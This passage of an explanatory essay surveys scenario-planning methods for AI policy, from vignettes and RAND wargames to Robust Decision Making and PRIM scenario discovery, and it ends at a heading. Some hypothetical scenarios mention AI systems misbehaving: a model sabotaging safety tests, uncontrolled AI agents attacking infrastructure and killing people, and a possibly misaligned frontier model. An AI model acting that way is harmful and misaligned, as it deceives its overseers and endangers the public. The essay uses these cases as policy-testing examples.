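The Centre's final set reflects both the filter and changes prompted by twenty outside experts and a number of later events. For example, the researchers had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but reviewers suggested that it might settle into a long standoff, so they wrote both endings. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each. One ending, "A bright winter", resembles the excluded open-model case. Open models are widely available and there is no catastrophe, but only because AI progress has stalled.

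The published scenarios appear on a chart with only two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, describe the axes as "not precisely defined" and the positions as approximate. The chart helps readers see roughly how the scenarios relate to each other, but it can't show which of the nine factors makes a policy fail.

### Fifteen million combinations, or one axis

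Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used 14 factors, four with four levels and ten with three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. They ended with four scenarios, but they did not find them by sifting these combinations for coherent ones.

Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts and others with some knowledge of AI risk, and collected 79 responses on how likely each condition was and 42 on how much impact it would have. They then paired the conditions and averaged each pair's scores. For example, AGI scored 0.51 for likelihood and a competitive "takeoff" in capabilities scored 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. A clustering algorithm sorted 1,120 such pairs into four groups, each made up of pairs with similar scores, and the researchers used these groups to assemble the scenarios.

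Similar scores don't mean two conditions would occur together. A flood and a bank failure might be equally likely and equally damaging but not belong in the same scenario. The paper examines correlations between conditions, but it bases the final grouping on likelihood and impact, so the huge number of combinations is weak evidence of how thoroughly the four scenarios cover the possibilities.

Convergence Analysis makes a related criticism, that the scenarios are only as useful for prediction as the expert forecasts behind them. This matters for the timing of advanced AI, which arrives after about 2062 in one scenario, between 2042 and 2062 in two, and before 2042 in the fourth. A government that weighted the four equally would have given arrival before 2042 only a quarter of the weight, but the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

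The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, instead used a single axis. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They score each on nine capabilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, and add two variants. In one, "Forgetful AI", progress continues but the systems remain poor at learning from experience. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities, but judge from evidence up to October 2025 that none of the four futures can be ruled out.

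This makes the scenarios easy to compare and leaves little room for contradictions between factors. A legislator can see what AI might be able to do in 2030 and ask whether a law would still apply. But the framework doesn't vary how many companies control the technology or whether governments cooperate, so it could test an emergency law's technical definitions much better than it could test the law's power to issue stop orders.

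### What shared axes gain and lose

Shared axes let analysts trace a policy's failure to a cause. In a full two-by-two matrix, neighboring cells differ on only one axis. If the emergency powers work when there is one fast-moving developer but fail when there are several, analysts can start by examining the number of developers.

Planners lose much of this benefit when they select a few scenarios from a larger grid. Two of GO-Science's 2026 scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", have the same capability score but differ on the other five axes. If a policy succeeds in one and fails in the other, any of the five axes could be the cause, or several together. To find out, planners would have to write intermediate scenarios that change one axis at a time.

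A common scenario set also gives people a shared language. GO-Science wants its scenarios to be a baseline across government, so that an education department and a security ministry can tell whether they are planning for the same future. It says departments use the scenarios widely, but wide use doesn't show that their decisions have improved.

The strongest argument for building a set this way is probably that the consistency checks make planners state which combinations they reject and why, so others can challenge their reasons. If the Centre's researchers had simply chosen five stories they liked, critics of their treatment of open models would have no stated reasons to challenge.

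But the same checks can make current opinion look like logic, because people have to judge plausibility by what they believe at the time. Those beliefs affect where they set the ends of the axes as well as which combinations they keep. In GO-Science's fastest scenario, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onward. Five months later, the AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds of reaching a similar point before 2028, so a department that treated the GO-Science scenario as its extreme case could be preparing for slower progress than it should. Adding more axes doesn't solve this, because the same limits apply to every combination.

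The other weakness is that the grid doesn't prompt authors to include events that no axis covers, such as a theft or a bankruptcy. Broad scenarios may also lack the detail needed to test a specific clause of a law, such as one on who can sign a stop order on a weekend. GO-Science encourages departments to use its scenarios as a starting point for their own narrower vignettes.

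## How do deliberately disjoint vignettes work?

Departments that follow GO-Science's advice and write narrower vignettes don't need to make them fit together. Planners test the policy against one vignette at a time, just as car makers run separate tests for frontal, side and rollover crashes. If no clause of the emergency law applies to a model that thieves have already published, the law has a gap, whatever happens in the other vignettes.

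Because the vignettes are disjoint, planners can add, drop or rewrite one without changing the rest. They can also include only the details needed to test a particular clause. For example, a vignette might set the crisis on a Saturday night to find out who can sign a stop order, and ignore the state of the economy. Writing two nearly identical vignettes wastes time, but it doesn't bias the verdict the way extra copies of a scenario bias an average.

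The drawback is that the results don't show how common failure is. Planners pick the vignettes for being unlike one another, so the set isn't a representative sample of futures, and a law that passes nine vignettes out of ten won't necessarily clear the same threshold in 90% of futures. The results do give planners a list of failures to fix or accept.

### Spreading the futures out

*Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* identifies two common faults in scenario sets. Either all the scenarios stay close to business as usual, or the set mixes conservative and extreme ones arbitrarily. One remedy is to measure how far apart the candidate scenarios are and use those distances to calculate which ones to include.

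Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015), in *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, developed a method of this kind for choosing among the hundreds or thousands of combinations that can survive a morphological analysis. They designed it to work even when people disagree about how to define the factors or what counts as diverse. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centers, has used it with partners to build regional scenarios about food security, livelihoods and environmental change.

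In a simple version of distance-based selection, planners describe every candidate future by the same list of factors. The distance d(a, b) between futures a and b is the number of factors on which they differ. The planners then look for the set S, containing k futures, whose two closest members are as far apart as possible:

max over S of [ min d(a, b), taken over all pairs a ≠ b in S ]

Suppose the team working on the emergency powers uses three factors: whether progress is slow or fast, whether there is one leading developer or many, and whether the largest data centers are at home or abroad. That makes eight futures, but the team has time for only four.

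| Set | The four futures | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix of speed and developers | slow/one/home, slow/many/home, fast/one/home, fast/many/home | 1 |
| Spread-out set | slow/one/home, slow/many/abroad, fast/one/abroad, fast/many/home | 2 |

No set of four can do better than 2. The spread-out set still includes all four combinations of speed and developers and, unlike the matrix, it puts the data centers abroad in two of them. But the team can no longer compare scenarios that differ on only one factor, because every pair in the spread-out set differs on two.

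Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, object that maximizing distance can leave out some levels of a factor. If progress can be slow, moderate or fast, for example, slow and fast are furthest apart, so moderate may never appear. They instead find the smallest number of futures that together include every level of every factor, while keeping the least consistent future in the set as consistent as possible. They applied this method for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization.

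Some evidence suggests that calculated sets are better than the usual ones. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) compared an optimization method with scenario matrices, generic archetypes and clustering, using a well-known simulation of neighborhood segregation. The optimization method produced more diverse, plausible and comprehensive sets. But Steinmann and colleagues had designed it to optimize those three qualities, and a more diverse set won't necessarily expose more failures in a policy.

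Measuring distance also brings back some of the shared structure that disjoint vignettes do without. The team has to score every story on the same list of factors, and any difference that isn't on the list is ignored. On the three factors above, a theft and a bankruptcy could count as the same future.

### Straining the policy in different ways

The distance between scenarios also doesn't measure whether they test different parts of a policy. A flood that closes the ministry and a strike that empties it are quite different stories, but both mainly test whether somebody else can sign a stop order. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) contrasts choosing scenarios for their diversity with choosing those that reveal a policy's weak points.

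Defense planners have a version of the second approach. Davis, Shaver and Beck (2008), in *Improving Strategic Planning at the Department of Defense*, recommend testing military options against a "spanning set", a group of cases that stresses the options in every critical dimension. An option that does well in all of them will quite likely suit real crises, even though no real crisis will match a test case.

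It might seem simpler to test against the worst case alone. Davis (2016), in *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense*, replies that no such case exists. If an enemy attacks with little warning, the defenders have less time to prepare, but the enemy has also had less time to mobilize and brings fewer forces. The three vignettes that opened the case for this method have the same property:

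| Vignette | What makes it hard for the ministry | What makes it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves publish a stolen model a week before an election | There is no training run left to stop | Nobody disputes that the theft happened |
| A foreign fund bids for a bankrupt developer's data centers | A law about training may not cover a sale | The sale takes months |
| Engineers report that a model sabotaged safety tests, and the company denies it | The evidence is contested | The ministry knows which company to order to stop |

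In Davis's procedure, analysts take one type of challenge, such as defeating a hostile regional power, and run many rough versions of it through a simple model. They plot the results on a map, with preparation time on one axis and the adversary's strength on the other, and color it to show where US forces would probably succeed, probably fail or face an uncertain result. They then use the map to pick a few cases that stress the forces in different ways to study more closely. Davis presents this as an extension of the Pentagon's 2010 defense review, which used different spanning sets to test the overall force.

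Davis argues that forces able to handle every case in the spanning set can also handle the cases in between. This is reasonable when difficulty always rises with quantity, as it does with the number of enemy divisions, but it can be wrong for AI policy. If there is overwhelming evidence that a model is dangerous, the company will probably comply with a stop order, and if there is no evidence, nobody will issue an order. A team that tested only these two extremes would miss what may be the hardest case, where the evidence is mixed, the company sues and a judge suspends the order.

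### Writing plausible histories of AI

AI forecasters have mostly written vignettes without using either of these selection methods. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) set out to write concrete, plausible histories of how AI might develop. Its organizers wanted to check whether abstract views about AI, especially that it would cause extinction or turn out safe, could be told as believable stories. They also hoped to spot recurring themes, reduce bias by filling out the range of possibilities, and build a collection for others to use.

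Participants wrote a draft, asked for comments on its realism and revised it, repeating this until the criticisms subsided. By October 2021, AI Impacts had held two small workshops and begun a collection of vignettes. The process is a decent check on internal consistency, since a critic can ask why the government does nothing in the third year of a story. But it can remove surprising futures that the critics wrongly find unrealistic. AI Impacts acknowledged that it had "no particular systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios", so it is hard to know how much the collection reduced bias.

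Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped organize a vignette workshop that June, published a longer story in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. "What 2026 Looks Like" describes each year from 2022 to 2026, with each year's events following from those of the year before. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for the first three years, 19 as entirely correct, 9 as ambiguous or partly correct and 7 as wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 entirely correct for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. One person did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the record is impressive for a story that Kokotajlo did not expect to come true in every detail.

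*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview, extended the check to the story's final year. Kokotajlo had foreseen that models would write "notes to self" before answering, that developers would combine many model calls into larger systems, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He had wrongly expected developers to build agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research. He also overestimated how fast the industry could build chip factories, and he conceded that he was probably wrong to expect AI propaganda to split the internet into ideological camps.

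A government that had used the story to test its policies in 2021 would have been unusually well prepared for AI agents but would have worried too much about propaganda. It would also have prepared too late for US restrictions on chip exports to China. The story placed these in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out. A vignette can include the right event and still mislead anyone who relies on its dates.

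Writing the story also led Kokotajlo to ask how chatbots would come to describe their own feelings and place in the world, which he says he would not otherwise have done. He guessed that companies would first make them deny having feelings and that market pressure would later favor more nuanced answers. He now considers this partly right. Collier doubts the role of market pressure, since Anthropic and xAI seem to have chosen their chatbots' personalities for ideological reasons. Even so, the example shows that writing a narrative can bring up a factor that nobody had listed as an axis.

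AI 2027, the later scenario by Kokotajlo's team, uses the same year-by-year method. It has a leading developer three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. The difference matters for policy because a stop order aimed at a single front-runner could look effective in the scenario but accomplish little in a race that close.

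### Putting officials inside the story

Unlike these stories, RAND's Infinite Potential exercises involve people who have to decide what to do. Ten to sixteen players take part in a two-hour crisis meeting, often in the roles of senior US national security officials. They receive a briefing, recommend a response, and then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse. Girven reported that by October 2025 the team had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. The number of exercises has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

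Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs of one crisis. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents spreading worldwide.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter or preempt Chinese action near Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks within days. They considered these responses mutually exclusive, so a plan that committed the government to either one in advance could be disastrous. This led them to ask for better ways to trace an attack quickly. They also looked for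 "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. (They didn't calculate regret in the technical sense, since nobody scored the options.)

In a second scenario, "Two Moonshots", China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have reached it already and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that the players' advice depended on how long they thought the government had to act, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored aggressive measures that would bypass normal government procedures.

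Comparing such different crises is a form of capability-based planning, which means choosing what abilities to hold based on what many scenarios would demand. Players in both of these crises wanted the government to be able to analyze dangerous AI systems quickly. By contrast, players in a third scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), asked for biological surveillance, among other things. All else being equal, an ability that players want in several unlike crises should get priority in a limited budget, but one that matters in a single crisis may still be worth having if that crisis would be terrible.

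The exercises are better evidence of what officials would want than of what would work, because Smith and colleagues had not yet given players the tracing ability they asked for, though they planned to in later runs. Not all the players were officials, either. In one of the four runs, nine of the twelve were junior analysts.

### Scenario scrutiny tests one plan in one story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends a related technique that starts from a policy proposal. Whoever has the proposal writes a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone in the story is passing up an action that would serve their interests.

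The team found a missing step in its plan this way. It wanted a story in which the US and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that codes better than the best humans. While writing it, the team realized that the agreement would be much harder to sustain unless each side could verify that the other had stopped, and that much of the technology needed for this didn't exist. It went back and added an earlier crash program to develop that technology, and this changed the team's real-world policy priorities.

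The same exercise works on the emergency law. The ministry orders a company to stop training on Monday, and on Tuesday the company reports that it has stopped. Inspectors need a way to check, perhaps from records of the company's chip use. If the law didn't already require the company to keep those records, the inspectors have only the company's word.

Other proposals fail because they don't address what happens later in the story. Someone who wants the US to beat China to AGI has to say what the US would do with a one-year lead while China raced to catch up. Advocates of making AI developers liable for harm have to explain how that would help when a company suspects its best model is misaligned but has a rival two months behind. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability might still be useful in other futures, or as part of a larger package.

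This test is fairly easy to pass because the writer has to find only one plausible future in which the policy works, and can choose events that suit it. A set of disjoint vignettes is a harder test because the policy has to cope with several futures, which its opponents may have written. The AI Futures Project similarly distinguishes scrutiny, which strengthens individual plans, from scenario planning, which explores the range of possibilities. It compares a successful story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand before awarding a contract but which isn't enough reason to award it.

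The team considers anchoring, or becoming too attached to one story, perhaps the biggest risk. Even a writer's best guess about the future may be unlikely, and people tend to overestimate the probability of events they can easily imagine. Readers also can't tell from a story which details its writer is confident about or which ones the policy depends on. The team's remedy is to favor policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds and to write several scenarios with different starting conditions, so this approach also uses a varied set.

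### Arbitrary choices, tangled causes and unknown gaps

Critics can fairly say that planners choose vignettes arbitrarily. This matters less for finding failures than for judging how serious they are. A loophole that a lawyer finds through a strange hypothetical is still real. But if most of the vignettes are about theft because the writers find theft exciting, the ministry may spend its money on preventing theft and neglect something more likely. Distance-based selection and spanning sets both reduce this bias, as does having people who oppose the law write some of the vignettes. Choosing axes doesn't avoid the problem, since GO-Science's experts picked their final five scenarios by vote.

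It can also be hard to tell which detail caused a failure. If the law fails when thieves publish a stolen model a week before an election, the cause might be the theft, the publication, the short notice or the distracted government. Planners can rerun the vignette four times, changing one detail each time. But if either of two details would be enough to cause the failure, changing them one at a time will show nothing, and the planners must also try the six possible pairs. Varying a single detail was useful in the Robot Insurgency exercise, where the players considered several possible culprits for the same attack. This let Smith and colleagues identify the question of blame as the one that changed the response. Often planners don't need a rerun, because they can see from the story where nobody had the authority to sign.

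The hardest objection to answer is that a collection of vignettes gives no measure of what it leaves out. Even varied stories can share an assumption that nobody notices. In RAND's exercises, for example, the crisis comes within 12 to 18 months, and players assume politics and foreign relations resemble today's unless the scenario specifies otherwise. A policy could do well in all nine crises and still fail under a different kind of government.

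One way to find gaps in a set of vignettes is to sort them after they are written. Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* describes a method from Norwegian defense research for dividing the entire range of outcomes in a subject into classes. Planners can then see which classes have no vignette. For instance, scoring the vignettes on GO-Science's six axes would show whether any of them combines high capability with low adoption. Sorting finds gaps only among the factors that someone thought to list.

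Planners can also count the new failures that each additional vignette reveals. If the last several vignettes, by writers with different backgrounds, reveal none, planners can reasonably stop commissioning more, although the writers may all have overlooked the same failure.

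## How does exploratory modeling find where a policy fails?

Exploratory modeling can test a policy against combinations of assumptions that no writer would have thought of. Nobody has a model that reliably predicts how a war, an economy or a new technology will turn out, but Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, argued that models have uses besides prediction. Analysts can experiment with one to help them reason about a system they don't fully understand. Each run shows what would follow if one set of assumptions were true, which can be useful even if nobody knows which set is true.

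### Insight without prediction

Researchers at RAND, where Bankes worked, had argued about this since the early 1980s. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the British task force faced a two-month voyage, and everyone knew which forces would fight. Skeptics challenged RAND's combat modelers to use their simulations to predict the war before it started. The modelers declined, saying that their models were for "insight". The skeptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions.

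Bankes pointed out in a 1992 RAND note, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, that even simple models often surprise the people who build them, because it is hard to work out in one's head what several assumptions imply together. A single plausible run in which a plan fails also refutes the claim that it can't fail. But 10,000 successful runs don't prove that claim, because the plan may fail in the next run or in some way that the model can't represent.

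Bankes compares the computer to a blackboard. People use a blackboard to keep track of a long calculation, but nobody believes a conclusion because it came from one. An exploratory study should likewise end in an argument that people can check for themselves, with model runs supporting some of the steps.

### Robust Decision Making, step by step

Robust Decision Making (RDM), which RAND developed from the 1990s on, turns this idea into a procedure. Analysts and decision makers first agree on the uncertainties they can't control, the policies they could adopt, the relationships that link actions to results (usually a simulation), and the measures for judging those results. The analysts then sample the uncertainties, run every policy in every sampled future, and look for what the failures have in common. Both groups use the findings to revise the policies, and the analysts test them again.

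The procedure is meant to work even over very long periods. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) ask which actions today would be consistent with our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. Their example is sustainable development. Nobody can say what the world economy will look like in 2100, but a government can find out which of this year's options would do badly under many different assumptions about it.

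An early RAND study by Robalino and Lempert (2000) shows how the steps fit together. Economists generally agree that a government trying to cut greenhouse gas emissions should put a price on carbon. Robalino and Lempert asked whether it should also subsidize low-carbon technology. They compared four policies: no action, a carbon tax, a subsidy, and both together.

Both instruments adapted to events. The tax rose each year but dropped back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended once the technology either reached a large enough market share or failed to reach a minimum share in time. The outcomes measured were the present value of world economic output and the level of emissions at mid-century.

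The relationships came from a simulation of many energy users choosing between high-, medium- and low-emission technologies. They didn't know exactly how well a new technology would work, but they learned from their own experience and from others who had tried it. The technology's cost could also fall as more users adopted it. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, including how risk-averse the users were and how much damage climate change would do.

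Thirty inputs with just two possible values each make 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, so analysts have to sample. A common method is Latin hypercube sampling. To choose 1,000 futures, it divides the range of every input into 1,000 equal bands and uses each band exactly once, pairing the bands of different inputs at random. Even a fairly small sample then covers the whole range of each input evenly, though it leaves out most combinations.

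Robalino and Lempert instead used a search algorithm to find futures that were as diverse as possible. They accepted only futures in which the model reproduced the growth and energy use of the previous fifty years, and in which new technology spread no faster than the fastest rate on record. This gave them 1,611 futures, in which mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten.

Testing four policies in all of these futures gives 6,444 cases. The tax alone and the tax combined with a subsidy consistently did better than the other two policies. To find out when each of these two did better, the researchers took the five inputs most strongly correlated with emissions and plotted each policy's regret for all ten pairs of these inputs. The tax alone did better where climate damage was small and new technology faced few barriers. The combination did better elsewhere. It was also the safer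 choice, because its regret was fairly small where the tax alone was best, while the tax's regret was fairly large where the combination was best.

Finally, the researchers searched for a future that would contradict their conclusion. They had looked closely at only a handful of the 30 inputs, so they used an algorithm to search the others. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no such future. This was a much harder test than rerunning the cases that had suggested the conclusion, but it was still limited to one model. The study didn't examine, for example, how a legislature could make its successors stick to the rules for the tax and the subsidy.

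That study examined a general choice between policy instruments, but water agencies have also used RDM on their own plans. In Southern California, analysts helped the Inland Empire Utilities Agency include policies that adapt to climate change in its long-range planning. The agency served 800,000 people and expected perhaps 300,000 more by 2025. In North Carolina, a related study helped Raleigh, Durham, Chapel Hill and Cary replace fixed operating rules with triggers based on the current risk of failure, and fixed investment plans with adaptive ones.

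Analysts working on the Colorado River built such an adaptive plan by calculating the best set of investments separately for many futures. The plan starts with the investments that appear in most of these sets and delays the others until it becomes clearer which kind of future is arriving.

### Peeling away the successes

Robalino and Lempert could read their results from ten plots, but each plot showed only two inputs, so a failure that depends on three might not have stood out. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, used statistical analysis of many model runs to identify the futures that mattered most for managing California's water. This became known as scenario discovery, the search through model runs for simple conditions that describe where a policy fails. Planners who use a scenario matrix choose their scenarios before they test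 the policy, whereas scenario discovery derives them from the test results.

In an invented example, analysts test a town's water plan in 10,000 simulated futures. Rainfall drops by 0 to 40%, demand grows by 0 to 40%, and the price of pipes also varies, with all values equally likely. In the model, the plan fails whenever the drop in rainfall and the growth in demand add up to more than 56 percentage points, which happens in 1,800 runs. The analysts can't see this simple rule because it results from thousands of lines of code. They have only a table of inputs and results.

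The most common algorithm for this job is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with a "box" that contains all 10,000 runs, 18% of them failures, and tests the effect of cutting a thin slice off either end of each input's range. Suppose each slice holds a tenth of the runs. Cutting off the tenth with the smallest drop in rainfall would remove 1,000 successes and no failures, raising the share of failures to 20%. Cutting off the tenth with the largest drop would remove about 550 failures and lower the share to about 14%. Cutting either end of the range of pipe prices would barely change the share.

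PRIM makes the cut that helps most, then repeats this on the runs that remain. After about ten cuts, the box contains only futures in which rainfall drops by more than about 16% and demand grows by more than about 16%. About half of the runs inside the box are failures, and hardly any failures are outside it. Further cuts raise the share of failures inside the box but start to leave some failures out. The method is called "patient" because it takes thin slices, so one poor cut does little harm. At the end, it tries pasting thin slices back on in case it has cut too much.

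Two numbers describe how well a box fits:

- Coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures
- Density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

For the town's water plan, three possible boxes compare as follows.

| Rainfall drop and demand growth both above | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 3,600 | 1,800 | 100% | 50% |
| 22% | 2,025 | 1,575 | 87.5% | 78% |
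| 28% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 100% |

A tighter box has higher density and lower coverage, and the best compromise depends on how the planners will use it. If they need a signpost for when to review the plan, the 16% box misses no failures, though half of the futures that trigger a review would have turned out fine. In the model, the plan always fails under the conditions in the 28% box, which makes that box more useful for convincing a skeptical town council that the plan has a serious flaw. But a council that prepared only for those conditions would still be exposed to half of the failures.

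Suppose the planners then add a recycling plant and test the revised plan. The plant lets the town avoid shortages until the two changes add up to 64 points, so shortages now occur in 800 runs instead of 1,800. But if demand grows by less than 4%, there are too few customers to pay for the plant, and the plan fails on cost in 1,000 runs where it used to succeed. The revised plan fails as often as the old one, but in a different set of futures. If the town waits to build the plant until demand has grown by 4%, it avoids the new failures, as long as it can finish the plant in time.

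### Boxes from real data

Real boxes are usually harder to interpret than this one. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a free software package, repeats a 2010 analysis by Bryant and Lempert. The data come from an energy model whose uncertain inputs include biomass supply and shifts in oil supply. Of 882 runs, 89 are of interest. PRIM's first box has a density of 100%, but it contains only 45 of these 89 runs, so its coverage is 51%. It also places conditions on six inputs.

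Six conditions are too many for most people to keep in mind. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) therefore treats interpretability as a third criterion alongside coverage and density. It cites advice to use no more than three or four boxes, each with conditions on two or three inputs. Analysts can simplify a box by dropping the conditions that matter least and accepting a lower density. To describe the remaining failures, they can apply PRIM again to the runs outside the first box, although every extra box makes the result harder to explain.

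Some conditions may also appear only by chance in the sample. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) warns that PRIM tends to overfit, finding patterns in noise. Analysts can check for this by rerunning the algorithm on parts of the data and counting how often each condition returns. In the energy data, a condition on the price of backup biomass returned in 70% of the reruns when analysts matched the original box's coverage and in 100% when they matched its density. A condition on how strongly oil responds to price returned in only 50% and 80%, respectively. Analysts can also run a significance test on each condition and discard boxes that fail it.

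Boxes fit some patterns badly however much data there is. The town's water plan starts to fail along a diagonal line, because it can withstand a larger drop in rainfall if demand grows less, and a box with sides parallel to the axes can't follow that line. Some algorithms cut at an angle. When ter Horst and colleagues compared one of these with PRIM and another standard algorithm on artificial shapes where they knew the right answer, it did not outperform them. Angled cuts also produce rules that add and subtract weighted amounts of economic growth, fuel prices and investment risk, which an official would struggle to check or explain.

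Scenario discovery usually sorts runs into passes and failures, so a shortage that lasts an afternoon can count the same as one that lasts all summer. Planners who care about the difference can repeat the search, counting only long shortages as failures, and see whether the policy still tends to fail under the same conditions.

### What thousands of runs can miss

The most serious limit is still what the model leaves out. Bankes warns that modelers tend to represent in detail what they know how to model and ignore the rest, which systematically biases the results. If a model of the emergency powers had no courts, no run would show a judge suspending a stop order. Running it a million times would only make the omission easier to forget, because the analysis would look thorough.

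The results also depend on the range that analysts choose for each input, often with little evidence. If they let demand in the town grow by up to 80% instead of 40%, the original plan fails in 55% of futures instead of 18%, although neither the plan nor the town has changed. The plan still fails at 56 points, though. Planners should therefore pay more attention to the conditions for failure than to the percentage of runs that fail. They can also widen a range until the plan starts to fail and then ask whether anyone finds that value plausible.

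Simple sampling treats the inputs as independent, which is often wrong. Dry weather makes people water their gardens more, so demand might grow as rainfall drops. The town's plan would fail in 30% of futures if larger drops in rainfall always came with larger growth in demand, and in none if they always came with smaller growth. Analysts can reduce this error by sampling related inputs together, or by rejecting combinations that don't fit the historical record, as Robalino and Lempert did. But past data are unreliable evidence about relationships that a new technology might change.

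Many organizations can't afford RDM, mainly because they would first have to pay someone to build a suitable model. Running the model can be expensive too. Testing 1,000 policies in 1,000 futures takes a million runs, which at a minute each would take almost two years on one processor. Renting many processors shortens the wait, and *REDS* (2019) aims to find good boxes from fewer simulation runs.

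Bankes recommends starting with a small, crude model, using it to find which factors matter to the decision, and adding detail only for those factors. The note illustrates the opposite approach with an imaginary combat simulation that includes every factor anyone can think of. The simulation grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its operators can run only a few cases. The project eventually collapses, and work on a successor begins immediately.

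Large models are also hard to trust, because outsiders have to rely on what Bankes calls a "priesthood" of people who know what is inside. A legislator who can't follow the analysis has no good way to tell a real weakness in a law from a mistake in the code. A short list of failure conditions helps, because people can discuss whether the conditions are plausible without reading the code, though a clear list doesn't show that the model behind it is sound. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, used experiments and interviews to study how well such results serve decision makers.

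The best reply to several of these objections is to use rival models. Bankes argues that when nobody can validate a model by experiment, no conclusion is safe until analysts have examined the alternatives. Analysts also no longer need to agree on a single model, so they can build several small ones, each designed to answer a particular question. If two economists disagree about how technology spreads, analysts can model both theories, and a policy that works under both is a better bet than one that works under only one.

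Rival models can still share a blind spot, especially if their builders trained in the same field. Building several also takes more work than building one of the same size. Rival models are perhaps most useful when their results differ. If a policy fails in one model and succeeds in another, analysts can trace the difference to a particular assumption and look for evidence that would show whether it holds. If that evidence doesn't exist yet, they at least know what to watch for.

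## What happens when one AI decision goes through all three methods?

In a model small enough to check by hand, anyone can look up the right answer and see which method finds it. The example below is invented, including the rules for when each policy fails. A ministry preparing for advanced AI asks four yes-or-no questions about the future:

- T, fast takeoff: does AI go from helping researchers to outperforming them within months?
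- O, open frontier models: can anyone download models about as capable as the best?
- C, international cooperation: do the leading AI powers share information and enforce common rules?
- W, early warning: does clear evidence of danger reach governments months in advance?

The answers give 2⁴ = 16 futures. Each future has a four-digit code in the order TOCW, so 1100 is a fast takeoff with open models, no cooperation and no warning.

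The definitions affect which futures make sense. Sarma and colleagues describe a fast takeoff as one that outpaces external observation. A fast takeoff with an early warning would then be close to a contradiction, which would rule out four of the 16 futures. Here T concerns only speed, so a warning can still come before a fast takeoff, perhaps from an accident with a weaker model.

### Three policies

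Under "wait for thresholds", the ministry decides now which AI capabilities would require action, and acts when tests detect one. This fails if takeoff is fast and there is no warning (T=1, W=0), because the danger arrives before anyone has acted. "License domestic developers" fails if frontier models are open and states don't cooperate (O=1, C=0), because people can download a foreign model that no license covers.

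"Build response capability" means training and equipping teams to contain an AI emergency. It fails if takeoff is fast, frontier models are open and there is no warning (T=1, O=1, W=0), because copies of the model are running on private computers everywhere before the teams mobilize. If any of these conditions is absent, the teams cope. Response capability therefore fails in 2 of the 16 futures, while waiting and licensing each fail in 4.

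Waiting resembles the "if-then commitments" of some AI developers, which name a dangerous capability and the safety measures it would trigger. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write that these commitments settle who acts and how without having to predict when. But they add that developers' thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the capability to respond when it fails, because a few bear the costs of preparing while the benefits are spread widely.

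### Four coherent scenarios

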